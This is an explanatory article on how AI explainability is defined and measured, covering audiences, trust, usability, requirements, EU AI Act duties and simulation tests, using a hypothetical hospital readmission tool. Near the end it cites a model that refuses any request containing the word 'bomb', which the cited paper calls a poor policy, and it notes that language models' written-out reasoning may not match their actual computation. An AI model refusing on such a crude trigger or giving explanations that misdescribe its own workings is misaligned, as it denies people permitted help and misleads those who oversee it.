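# Measuring the explainability of AI systems: understandability, trust and usability

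## What it means for a system to be explainable

Explainability is the degree to which a system's explanations let a given audience understand a given aspect of it in a given context. The term is used mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, because many AI systems run on rules that nobody wrote. Engineers train a model using a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them or more, until its outputs fit the examples in the data. Such a model may predict very well, but someone who reads its numbers will learn almost nothing about why it turned down a particular loan or flagged a particular patient. The research field that works on this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI.

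People want explanations for different reasons. Developers look for faults, a hospital that buys a system may worry more about whether its staff will follow the output when they should overrule it, and a patient may want to know what to do about a prediction. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that the transparency and oversight duties in the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act also vary with the application, and that these laws do not require the same kind of explanation for every output. Anyone measuring explainability therefore has to define it first.

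### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

Researchers use the term "explainability" and related terms inconsistently. ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards, acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025). Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, observe that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably. Zhong finds that authors disagree about how explainability and interpretability are related. Some hold that a model whose workings are open to view explains its outputs by default, so interpretability comes first. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that many interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Survey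 writers tend to treat the two words as synonyms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) reserves "interpretability" mainly for explanations constructed after a model has been trained, which is nearly the opposite of the word's other common meaning, a model that needs no such explanations. If a product is said to score well on interpretability, a buyer can't tell from the word alone what the vendor measured.

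An explanation is something a person sees or hears, such as a chart or a few sentences. In a March 2025 draft of their specification, ISO and IEC distinguish two things an explanation can express: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, and a justification, which gives grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they led to it. For example, an examiner who fails a candidate out of dislike, then points to real mistakes in the paper, has given a justification but not the rationale.

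Some researchers are content with justifications. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI. Clark argued that an explanation can show why a conclusion is valid without reflecting what the model did to reach it. That may be enough for somebody who only wants to check the answer, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know what drove the decision.

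A model has what ISO and IEC call "intrinsic" interpretability if it is simple enough to follow directly. One example is a scoring card that adds a point for each earlier hospital stay. Access to a model's parameters is not enough, because, as their draft notes, a structure with millions of parameters is usually not intelligible even to someone who can inspect every one of them.

Transparency means disclosing information about a system, such as the data its developers used, its known limits and how well it performs. A company could publish a model's complete code and training records without helping most of its customers understand it.

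ISO and IEC define explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The word "given" implies that explainability is always relative to a particular audience.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, define explainability relative to an aspect of a system and a target group, since there is no single explanation of a system as a whole. They define a representation of information as an explanation of aspect X for target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes it comes to understand X. A system S is then explainable by means M, with respect to X and G, if and only if M can produce such an explanation. M may be the system itself, a printed manual or a human expert.

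Their running example is a car's navigation system that leads the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because a traffic message reported an accident. An engineer who reads the message log will understand the detour, but the average driver won't. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident may be all the driver needs. The log therefore explains the detour to the engineer but not to the driver, even though the system, the aspect being explained and the underlying information are the same for both.

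Because of the word "representative" in the definition, the symbol still counts as an explanation for drivers even if one driver can't read maps. But somebody has to decide which abilities a representative driver has. Bohlender and Köhl mention a spoken explanation, which a deaf person can't process. Whether it counts as an explanation for the group depends on whether hearing is among the abilities that define the group. In a study of explainability, researchers make that decision when they choose their participants, whether or not they notice.

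Bohlender and Köhl saw that a complicated matter might be explainable to someone with an hour to spare and not to someone with ten seconds, but they left context for later work. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) added it to the definition in *Exploring Explainability*, after reviewing 229 papers and debating rival definitions with philosophers and psychologists. In their version, a system is explainable with respect to an aspect, relative to an addressee, in a context, if and only if some explainer can give information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context. The aspect might be the criteria behind one decision, the model's internal parameters, its accuracy, or what it knows about the user. The context covers the task and surroundings, including time pressure and the stakes.

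Definitions of this form are all or nothing, which is awkward for measurement because most explanations produce only partial understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four relational definitions and adopts softer wording, in which an explanation *contributes to* understanding, to allow for degrees.

Leue and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, under which only provably correct information counts as an explanation. They reason that false explanations serve no worthwhile goal, which is hard to dispute. But they have in mind systems that engineers build from formal models, where one can derive a correct explanation from the model, and even there they concede that a model of the surroundings will contain idealisations. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large trained network, so hardly any explanation of one would meet the strict definition.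 It seems more practical to treat fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the system's output, as a separate quality and to check it separately. That check is still necessary, because someone who has absorbed a false explanation only thinks they understand, and Bohlender and Köhl insist that this is not understanding.

### Kinds of explanation, and a hospital example

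Explanations of AI systems come in many forms, and a few recur often enough to need describing.

A feature-importance explanation gives each input, or feature, a weight that shows how far it pushed a prediction up or down. Zhong describes two common methods. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the case and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the difference between the prediction and a reference value among the inputs.

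A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, an applicant who was denied a loan would have got it with a slightly higher income. The person may not be able to make such a change.

A language model, a system trained to produce text, can also write out its reasoning in steps before or alongside an answer. These steps are often easy to follow, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

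A hypothetical hospital uses a tool that predicts how likely each patient is to be readmitted after going home. Clinicians see the prediction when they plan the discharge, and the hospital is considering two ways of explaining it. Display A is a bar chart of feature weights, with one bar for each input, such as earlier admissions, length of stay or number of medicines. Display B is a short, fluent text that gives reasons for the prediction. The underlying model is the same for both.

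Suppose the tool's developer opens display A and finds a long bar beside "number of medicines". She knows that the bar describes the model's behaviour, not what the medicines do to the body. She may suspect that the model treats a long medication list as a stand-in for severe illness, or that a faulty data field has inflated the count, and she knows where to look next. The system is explainable to her, when she is working at her desk and wants to know which inputs moved this prediction.

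A patient shown the same chart on the morning of discharge may conclude that his medicines are what will put him back in hospital, and that he'd be safer without some of them. The chart contains nothing false, but he lacks the background to read it, and it doesn't address what he wants to know. Zhong observes that an affected person typically asks why an outcome occurred or what could change it, whereas a developer inspects the data and the model's structure. A plain sentence about follow-up care might help the patient but give the developer nothing to debug. The clinician wants to know whether the prediction matches what she has seen on the ward. No one can say whether the hospital's tool is explainable until the hospital specifies who the explanation is for and what that person needs to know.

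### Understandability, trust and usability

Much of the work on measuring explainability looks at its effects on people. Understandability, trust and usability are among the effects that researchers measure most. Chazette and colleagues catalogued 57 system qualities that explainability might influence, and the literature they reviewed reports both benefits and harms for understandability, trust and usability.

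Understandability is how easily an audience can understand the system from what they see of it. Like explainability, it is a property of the system relative to that audience. It differs from the understanding people actually reach, which can be measured in two ways. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system, and tested understanding is how well they do when a researcher asks them to predict its outputs or answer questions about it. Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both, because a gap between them reveals overconfidence or underconfidence. They add that the right depth of understanding varies: a driver needs to know how to operate a car, while a mechanic needs to know how it works inside. Better understanding can lower trust. When a clinician learns that the readmission tool has no information about whether anyone at home can help the patient, she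 understands the tool better and has good reason to rely on it less.

Trust is a user's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It is easy to confuse with reliance, which is the behaviour of following the system's output or handing a task over to it. Stumpf and colleagues warn that reliance can indicate trust but does not entail it. A nurse might follow a tool every day because hospital policy requires it, yet privately think it worthless. Ideally, reliance is appropriate, meaning that users follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Trust can rise without reliance becoming more appropriate, since confident prose may reassure a reader who has understood very little. Explanations can even lead people to agree with incorrect suggestions, which Chazette and colleagues record among the harms.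 People then do their task worse while trusting the system more.

Usability has the most settled definition of the three. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines it as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. ISO stresses that usability is an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, so here too, the claim that a product "is usable" is incomplete without the users, goals and context. If a coloured flag replaced the explanation in the readmission tool, clinicians might well work faster and complain less, but they would learn nothing about why the flag is red. A more thorough explanation may improve understanding but reduce usability, because it takes time to read and too much information can overwhelm people. Usability also differs from usefulness, which is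 whether the explanation improves the decision or task it is meant to support. A display can be quick and pleasant to use without changing any discharge plan.

### Measuring what nobody can see

We cannot directly observe how much a clinician trusts a piece of software. Physical fitness poses the same problem, and the vocabulary for dealing with it is easier to learn from that example.

Fitness is a construct, meaning a quality that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from indicators. An operationalisation is the concrete procedure that turns a construct into data. For fitness, it might be the distance a person covers in a twelve-minute run, their pulse after a flight of stairs, or their answers to a questionnaire. These measures won't always agree. A strong swimmer with a bad knee will do poorly on the run because of the knee, not because of poor fitness. Merging the results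 into a composite score makes sense only if the separate numbers can be meaningfully added.

The literature also describes several different procedures as measurements of trust in AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes one study in which participants answer the question "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and another in which they say whether the explanation adds to their trust in the model's predictions. A further study estimates trust from people's behaviour over time as the AI makes errors. The first question is about how much participants trust the AI, the second is about whether they think the explanation increased their trust, and the behavioural estimate might equally be a measure of reliance.

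Questionnaires usually include several statements because any single one may measure poorly. Suppose the fitness questionnaire has five. If people who agree strongly with one tend to agree strongly with the rest, the questionnaire has high internal consistency. Researchers often report this as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the statements become more closely related. Alpha also rises when researchers add more statements of the same kind, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its statements are only modestly related.

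A questionnaire can have a high alpha without measuring fitness. If all five statements are variations on "I enjoy sport", people will answer them consistently, but the score will measure enthusiasm. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, and most of that evidence has to come from outside the questionnaire. For example, high scorers should last longer on a treadmill, and scores should rise after three months of training. Such evidence holds only for the people who supplied it. A statement about climbing stairs without getting out of breath may work well for most adults, but it can't measure the fitness of someone who uses a wheelchair. Similarly, a question about display A might separate developers who understand the model from those who don't, but mainly test whether patients can read a bar chart.

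## Stating what is to be measured

Suppose the hospital writes into its contract that the readmission tool "must be explainable". The vendor could deliver display A, display B or a long technical manual and claim to have complied, and the hospital could not show otherwise. If it had asked for accuracy, it could have named a standard metric and a pass mark. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) points out that developers have well-defined metrics for predictive performance but no agreed criteria or protocols for explainability.

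To make a claim that a test could refute, the hospital has to decide what people should understand (the object), who those people are (the audience), what they need the understanding for (the purpose), and which qualities will count as success (the dimensions). The dimensions come last because they depend on the purpose, which usually depends on the audience.

### Object, audience and purpose

In a talk at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, the philosopher Timo Speith argued that evaluators should attend more closely to whether they are measuring someone's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. For display A, each needs a different test. A clinician understands the explanation if she can read the chart, for instance by saying which input has the longest bar. She understands the output if she can say why the model gave this patient a high risk.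 She understands the model if she can anticipate its predictions for patients she hasn't seen. Someone could read every bar correctly and still fail the other tests, because one patient's feature weights reveal little about how the model treats another patient. If the chart misrepresents the model, someone who reads it correctly will also be confident in a false account of how the model works.

Different audiences need different explanations. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A doctor who gets a warning of possible heart failure wants the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and some idea of how the prognosis would change if certain factors changed. An auditor needs a trail of the decisions that both the algorithm and the staff made.

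Some critics cite these differences as an argument against explainability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that an explanation written for a manufacturer will give a clinician almost no insight, while one simple enough for a patient will be of little use to the clinician. The critics conclude that current methods for explaining a model after training can't meet these different needs. A milder conclusion is that the hospital should write a separate requirement for each audience.

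Gilpin and colleagues add a constraint that buyers may overlook, which is what the system can explain. Even a clear requirement can be impossible to meet. If the readmission model has learned only which records tend to precede a readmission, it contains no information about what causes one, so no display can show the cause.

The same person can need an explanation for different purposes. A clinician might look at display A to decide whether to overrule one prediction, and a month later sit on the committee that decides whether to keep the tool. For the first decision she needs to know what drove that patient's score, while for the second she needs to know where the model tends to go wrong, which a chart about one patient does little to show.

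### Rewriting a vague requirement

In software engineering, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do, and engineers have long-standing rules for writing good ones. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) adapted such rules to explainability in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They collected candidate properties from the literature and from interviews with three developers, asked 20 practitioners to rate and rank them, and kept ten: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several of these overlap, but each comes with a writing instruction, and some are quite strict. The writer must give measurable criteria such as times, counts or percentages for verifiability, limit each requirement to one goal for singularity, and state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour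 and the expected outcome for completeness.

A typical first attempt for the readmission tool might read: "The tool should provide appropriate, user-friendly explanations so that users can understand and trust its predictions." Obaidi and colleagues name both "appropriate" and "user-friendly" as expressions to avoid. The sentence also joins two goals with "and", leaves "users" undefined, and gives no occasion on which the explanation should appear and no way to check it. Here is a version that follows the guideline more closely, with invented numbers:

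> When a discharge clinician opens a patient's readmission prediction, the tool shall show the inputs that raised or lowered it most. In the test, discharge clinicians will look at the display for each of 10 patients and state whether the prediction would rise or fall if one named input changed. The hospital will accept the display if at least 80% of the clinicians are correct for at least 8 of the 10 patients.

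The revised requirement now specifies the individual output as the object, discharge clinicians as the audience, and tested understanding as the dimension. The test concerns single patients because the purpose is to decide whether to accept or overrule a prediction. If rises and falls are equally likely, someone who guesses will get 8 or more out of 10 right only about 5% of the time. The revised requirement no longer includes trust, which needs a separate requirement.

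The testers should get the correct answers by changing the input and running the model again. If they took the answers from the display, clinicians who read the display carefully would score well even where it was wrong about the model.

Following the guideline doesn't ensure that the hospital has chosen the right audience. Practitioners in the survey often put correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left out both correctness and audience orientation because nobody can judge either from the wording alone. Good structure achieves little unless the writer has first worked out the audience and the content, as one of their examples shows. The requirement, written with a language model's help, was that a mathematics app explain its interface, with tooltips and clear error messages among the suggested means. It didn't specify which parts of the interface were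 confusing, when the explanations should appear or how anyone would verify them. Developers rated it the hardest to implement of the requirements that participants wrote with the model's help.

The guideline is a sensible checklist, but the evidence for it is thin. Six practitioners wrote requirements by hand and then with software based on the guideline, and average writing time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Since everyone worked by hand first, practice may account for some of the gain. Eighteen developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. The practitioners had the guideline in both conditions, and nobody has yet compared using it with using no checklist, so we don't know whether it improves requirements.

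### Rival lists of dimensions

The rewritten requirement covers only tested understanding, but the hospital will probably care about other qualities too. Researchers have drawn up many lists of such qualities to choose from.

A short list of properties to measure consists of understandability, trust and usability. All three concern the people who use the system, which makes the list easy to explain to a hospital board. But it omits fidelity, so a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model could score well on all three. It also omits usefulness, and therefore doesn't cover whether anyone's discharge plan improved.

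Combi and colleagues (2022) proposed that explainability in medicine arises when a system combines four characteristics, which *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) summarises. Interpretability is how well a user can sense why the system reached a decision and anticipate its output. Understandability is how well a user can find out how the system works. Usability is ease of operation, and usefulness is practical worth. An intensive-care doctor responding to an alarm needs interpretability because she has to know at once which vital signs set it off, while a team evaluating the system later needs understandability.

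Combi and colleagues use these terms differently from other people. They would class the test in the hospital's rewritten requirement, which asks clinicians to anticipate outputs, as a test of interpretability, though many researchers would call it a test of understanding. Combi and colleagues also leave trust and fidelity off their list.

The experts' list of four characteristics also leaves out calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated tool gives each patient in a large group a 30% risk of coming back, about 30% of them will. Bakumenko and colleagues treat calibration as part of technical reliability, separate from the four characteristics. But they also cite interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a sort of explanation, so an audience may want something from an explanation that the list doesn't include.

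*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate explanations and identifies twelve properties, called the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co".

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How accurately the explanation reflects the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it accounts for |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
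| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | How well it distinguishes this output from other possible ones |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated the features in it are |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about uncertainty |
| Context | How well it suits the user's needs |
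| Coherence | How well it agrees with what people already know or believe |
| Controllability | How far the user can adjust it or interact with it |

These are mostly properties of the explanation, and a developer can check several of them by computer, without participants. Correctness is another name for fidelity, which is missing from both shorter lists. Trust doesn't appear, and understanding is covered only indirectly, through properties such as compactness that should make an explanation easier to understand.

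High scores aren't always desirable. Gilpin and colleagues mention an explanation of a cancer classifier that highlighted the name of the hospital on the image. The explanation accurately reflected a faulty model, so it would score well on correctness but badly on coherence, since no doctor believes that a hospital's name indicates cancer. It would still be useful to a developer looking for faults. If the vendor had tuned the explanations for coherence, the fault might have stayed hidden.

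In his Dagstuhl talk, Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, in which he found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI. He pointed to synonyms, overlapping terms and ambiguous concepts among them, so the count doesn't mean that explainability has 250 dimensions. For example, researchers use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "correctness" for much the same thing. Stumpf and colleagues define stability as the consistency of explanations for similar inputs. Nauta and colleagues call this continuity and use "consistency" for something else. Speith proposed building more coherent frameworks, in which researchers specify what they are measuring, such as whether "understanding" means understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. Two studies that use the same word for different things would then no longer look comparable.

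The hospital can combine criteria from more than one list. For clinicians at discharge, it could reasonably take correctness from Nauta and colleagues, usefulness from Combi and colleagues, and tested understanding of the output, then define each in a sentence.

### Are trust and usability parts of explainability?

Researchers disagree about whether trust and usability are parts of explainability or effects of it.

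Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, regard understandability, trust and usability as effects. They describe a chain of steps: a method supplies information, the information helps someone understand an aspect of the system, and that understanding affects the outcomes people wanted, such as trust or better performance. Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *A Means to what End?*, likewise call explainability a means to an end. Sovrano and Vitali, who propose a computed score in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), treat usability as an effect that explainability should have on people, and use it as an external check on their score.

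Other researchers define explainability more broadly. Zhang and colleagues count satisfaction and the intention to use explanations among its dimensions, and Combi and colleagues include usability and usefulness. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) introduces a separate term, causability, for the quality of explanations, by analogy with usability as the quality of use. This accounts for the user's side without broadening the meaning of "explainability".

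The best argument for including usability is that explainability depends on the audience and the context. If a clinician has one minute and the explanation is behind six menus, she won't get to it in time. This argument is more persuasive for the usability of the explanation than for that of the whole tool, because fixing a slow login makes the tool more usable without helping anyone understand a prediction.

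Trust is harder to defend as a part of explainability. Speith and Langer note that an explanation may raise trust by making an output look justified, without improving anyone's understanding. Gilpin and colleagues recall a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people accepted information that had the form of an explanation but no content. Her assistants asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier "because I have to make copies", and this worked about as well as a real reason, at least when the favour was small. If trust were part of explainability, a vendor could make a system more explainable by adding explanations with no content. People also come to trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations, such as colleagues' opinions or good marketing.

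The choice affects what data the hospital collects. If trust and usability are parts of explainability, the hospital can show clinicians display B and give them one questionnaire that covers every dimension. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a scale close to this, the explanation satisfaction scale. One of its statements is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", and others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, complete and useful to the person's goals. If the hospital adds up the answers, a clinician who liked the text but learned nothing may get the same total as one who learned a great deal but disliked the layout.

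If they are effects, one questionnaire isn't enough. The hospital has to compare clinicians who see the explanation with another group, for example clinicians who see only the prediction. It also has to measure understanding separately, to find out whether trust rose because understanding did. Speith and Langer observe that researchers who measure outcomes such as trust usually assume this link and rarely test it. When an explanation fails to produce the outcome, they can't tell whether it failed to improve understanding or whether better understanding failed to produce the outcome.

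Suppose clinicians with display B trust the tool more than those who see only the prediction, but are no better at anticipating its outputs. If trust is part of explainability, display B has made the tool more explainable. If trust is an effect of explainability, the display has created trust without understanding, which is a reason to be wary of it. The second reading seems right, because explainability concerns what an audience can understand. The comparison group takes time and money, but the hospital can use its results under either reading, whereas it couldn't separate trust from understanding after combining them into a single total.

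### How the purpose sets priorities

Deters and colleagues evaluate explanations with goal-oriented heuristics, rules of thumb tied to the quality goal an explanation should serve, such as transparency or user satisfaction. They do this because an explanation can be good for one goal and poor for another, so it cannot be judged good or bad in general. Stumpf and colleagues agree that developers can rarely optimise every criterion at once. For example, a chart showing every input might suit an auditor but slow a clinician down.

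Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar set priorities for several purposes, including auditing a system and improving it. An auditor checks whether a system meets certain criteria, for example that no protected attribute, such as ethnicity, unduly influences its decisions. For auditing, the seminar report gives top priority to the auditor's actual understanding and to the fidelity, stability and coverage of the explanations, where coverage means accounting for as many cases as possible. Explanations of the whole model help most, though an odd explanation of a single case may give the auditor something to investigate. Human-AI performance and reliance are not relevant, because the auditor is not using the tool to make decisions.

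When explanations are used to improve a model, the most important measure is performance, meaning whether the corrected model, or the people working with it, get more answers right. A developer or medical expert uses the explanations to find out why the model made a mistake and how to correct it. The explanations should also be faithful, stable and understandable, and should suggest something the person can do. Satisfaction among end users matters less. Stumpf and colleagues stress that a better model after the update does not show that the explanations helped, since the experts might have fixed it without them. The study therefore has to compare experts who had explanations with experts who did not.

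Their auditing list also contains self-reported trust, on the grounds that auditors should believe they trust the system. This is a strange goal, because an auditor who discovers that the readmission tool treats one ethnic group unfairly should trust it less, even though the explanations that led her to the discovery have worked. Trust might be worth recording in an audit, but a high score shouldn't count in the explanations' favour.

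Some audits need evidence that explanations can't supply. Stumpf and colleagues give the example of a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An explanation might show that income led to a refusal, but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

Clinicians use the tool to plan discharges, so appropriate reliance and the quality of their decisions should be among the main things measured for them, though an auditor can ignore both. If the hospital wants one display to serve its clinicians, auditors and developers, it will need to test the display separately with each group. Display A might well pass with the developers and fail with the clinicians.

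### Laws, standards and the missing threshold

The main explanation duties in the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, when a deployer bases a decision on such a system and the decision significantly affects someone, that person has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which the deployer must provide.

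Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency, a word that Obaidi and colleagues tell requirement writers to avoid. The vague wording is partly excusable because the law covers everything from recruitment software to surgical robots, but it leaves the hospital to work out the details.

An amendment changed the dates in 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much force Article 86 has before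 December 2027, because legislators postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly, according to the text of Article 111 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

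The rules for the readmission tool depend heavily on how it is classified. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives August 2028 as the deadline for medical devices. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right to an explanation under Article 86 extends only to systems in Annex III. If the tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device, its patients may therefore not have that right, though they might still have rights under data protection law.

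Technical standards could in principle supply the missing number. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. But the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

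*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2021, sets out what an explainable system should do. The system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Its explanations should be meaningful to their audience and should accurately reflect how the system works. It should operate only under the conditions for which its developers designed it and when it has enough confidence in its output. The principles of meaningfulness and accuracy correspond roughly to understandability and fidelity. The last principle would require the readmission tool to withhold or flag a prediction for a child if its developers had trained it only on adults. NIST does not attach scores to the principles. ISO and IEC's 2025 specification, TS 6254, is also guidance. It describes methods and the stakeholder objectives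 that each can serve, but does not set a pass-or-fail test for products.

So the 80% in the hospital's requirement would have no legal authority, and the hospital would have to defend it on other grounds, such as the harm a misread prediction could do to a patient. In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022), Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues argue for minimal explainability criteria that reflect the needs of the main groups in healthcare. A minimum for each group would be easier to justify than one figure for all of them.

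The law may still constrain the choice of metric. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) infers four requirements from the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. A metric should be risk-focused, measuring whether explanations help people assess risks to fundamental rights, and model-agnostic, working for every kind of AI the Act regulates. It should also be goal-aware, or flexible enough for different audiences and uses, and intelligible and accessible, with published details and reproducible results. The final Act does not lay down these requirements.

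Existing metrics tend to sacrifice some of these demands to meet others. Questionnaires and tests with people work for any model and can be adapted to the audience's goals, but Sovrano and colleagues consider them expensive and hard to reproduce. Computed metrics based on causes, such as fidelity, are cheaper to repeat but tend to fit only particular kinds of explanation and leave out most of what the audience wants to know. In their survey, Sovrano and colleagues rate a score for how well a text answers relevant questions as meeting nearly all the demands, though two of them had invented it. Their criticism of studies with people also seems too harsh, because a hospital can make its study repeatable, if not cheap, by publishing its questions, patient cases and scoring rules. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that different metrics may complement one another, so for display A the hospital could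 combine a computed check of fidelity with a test of what clinicians understand.

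## Measuring understandability

The hospital can measure perceived understanding quickly by showing clinicians the readmission tool and having them rate "I understand how this tool works" from 1 to 7. Testing understanding takes more work, because somebody has to write questions that have right answers. Both methods measure how well the people in the study understand the tool, and the hospital has to infer from that how understandable the tool is. It is also worth recording how long clinicians spend with the tool, because if they reach the same test score after one minute with display A and ten minutes with display B, the tool is more understandable with A.

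### Understanding as a set of abilities

A test of understanding needs a description of what a person who understands can do. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding as six groups of abilities, drawn from philosophy, psychology, education and other fields. The examples in the table apply these abilities to the readmission tool.

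| Ability | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output or explanation refers to | Say what a bar in display A stands for |
| Assessing | Judge when an output is inadequate | Notice a rating that rests on a faulty record |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will output | Say whether the tool will rate a new patient as high risk |
| Intervening | Change something to reach a chosen result | Name a change to the record that would lower the rating |
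| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe how the parts work together | Describe why the rating rose after another admission |
| Designing | Specify a whole system that meets given requirements | Specify the parts of a comparable tool |

Speith and colleagues draw these abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is only a tendency, since a developer may be able to explain exactly how the model produced a rating and still lack the medical knowledge to judge whether the rating was reasonable. Not every explanation should aim for the top, because a clinician planning a discharge does not need to design the tool.

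This account is attractive mainly because it is practical. A researcher can watch a clinician predict a rating, but can't watch her manipulate mental representations, which is how some philosophers describe understanding. However, someone might have the ability without the understanding. Speith and colleagues accept that a person can learn to predict a system purely by observing its inputs and outputs. For example, a ward clerk who has seen a thousand ratings might anticipate the next one without knowing how the model works.

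So a good prediction score is weak evidence that a developer could repair the model. It also doesn't show whether a clinician can assess a rating, which she must do before overruling it. Researchers still rely heavily on prediction tests, probably because they are easy to score by comparing people's predictions with the system's actual outputs.

### Simulation tests and comprehension questions

Researchers call prediction tests simulation tests, because the participant has to simulate the model in her head. There are two main kinds.

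In forward simulation, participants study a set of cases with the system's outputs and explanations. They then predict the system's output for new cases without seeing explanations. The score is the share of predictions that match the system's output.

Participants are scored on whether they predict the tool's output, even when that output is wrong. A clinician who correctly expects a patient to come back gets no credit if the tool rated the patient as low risk. Participants easily give their own opinion instead, so Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told theirs to predict the answer of a "robot", whatever they believed themselves.

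The choice of cases matters for the same reason. If the tool and the clinicians are both usually right, the clinicians will often match its outputs without understanding it. The test therefore needs cases in which the system does something that an informed person wouldn't expect. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, trained their participants on ten correct and ten wrong outputs of a text classifier, chosen to expose its quirks. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a language model to predict the answers of the model under study, and kept only questions on which the two models disagreed about the right answer. Such a test is hard to pass on general knowledge, but it will understate how often people predict the system's outputs in everyday use.

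In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case with the system's output, then predict the output for a changed version of the same case. The hospital's requirement that its discharge clinicians can tell whether a prediction would rise or fall is a test of this kind. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers. Someone who has read a good explanation of the first answer should be able to predict the change, because the explanation should have mentioned age.

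An explanation can pass this test even if it describes bad behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The paper calls this a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it would let an auditor predict every refusal.

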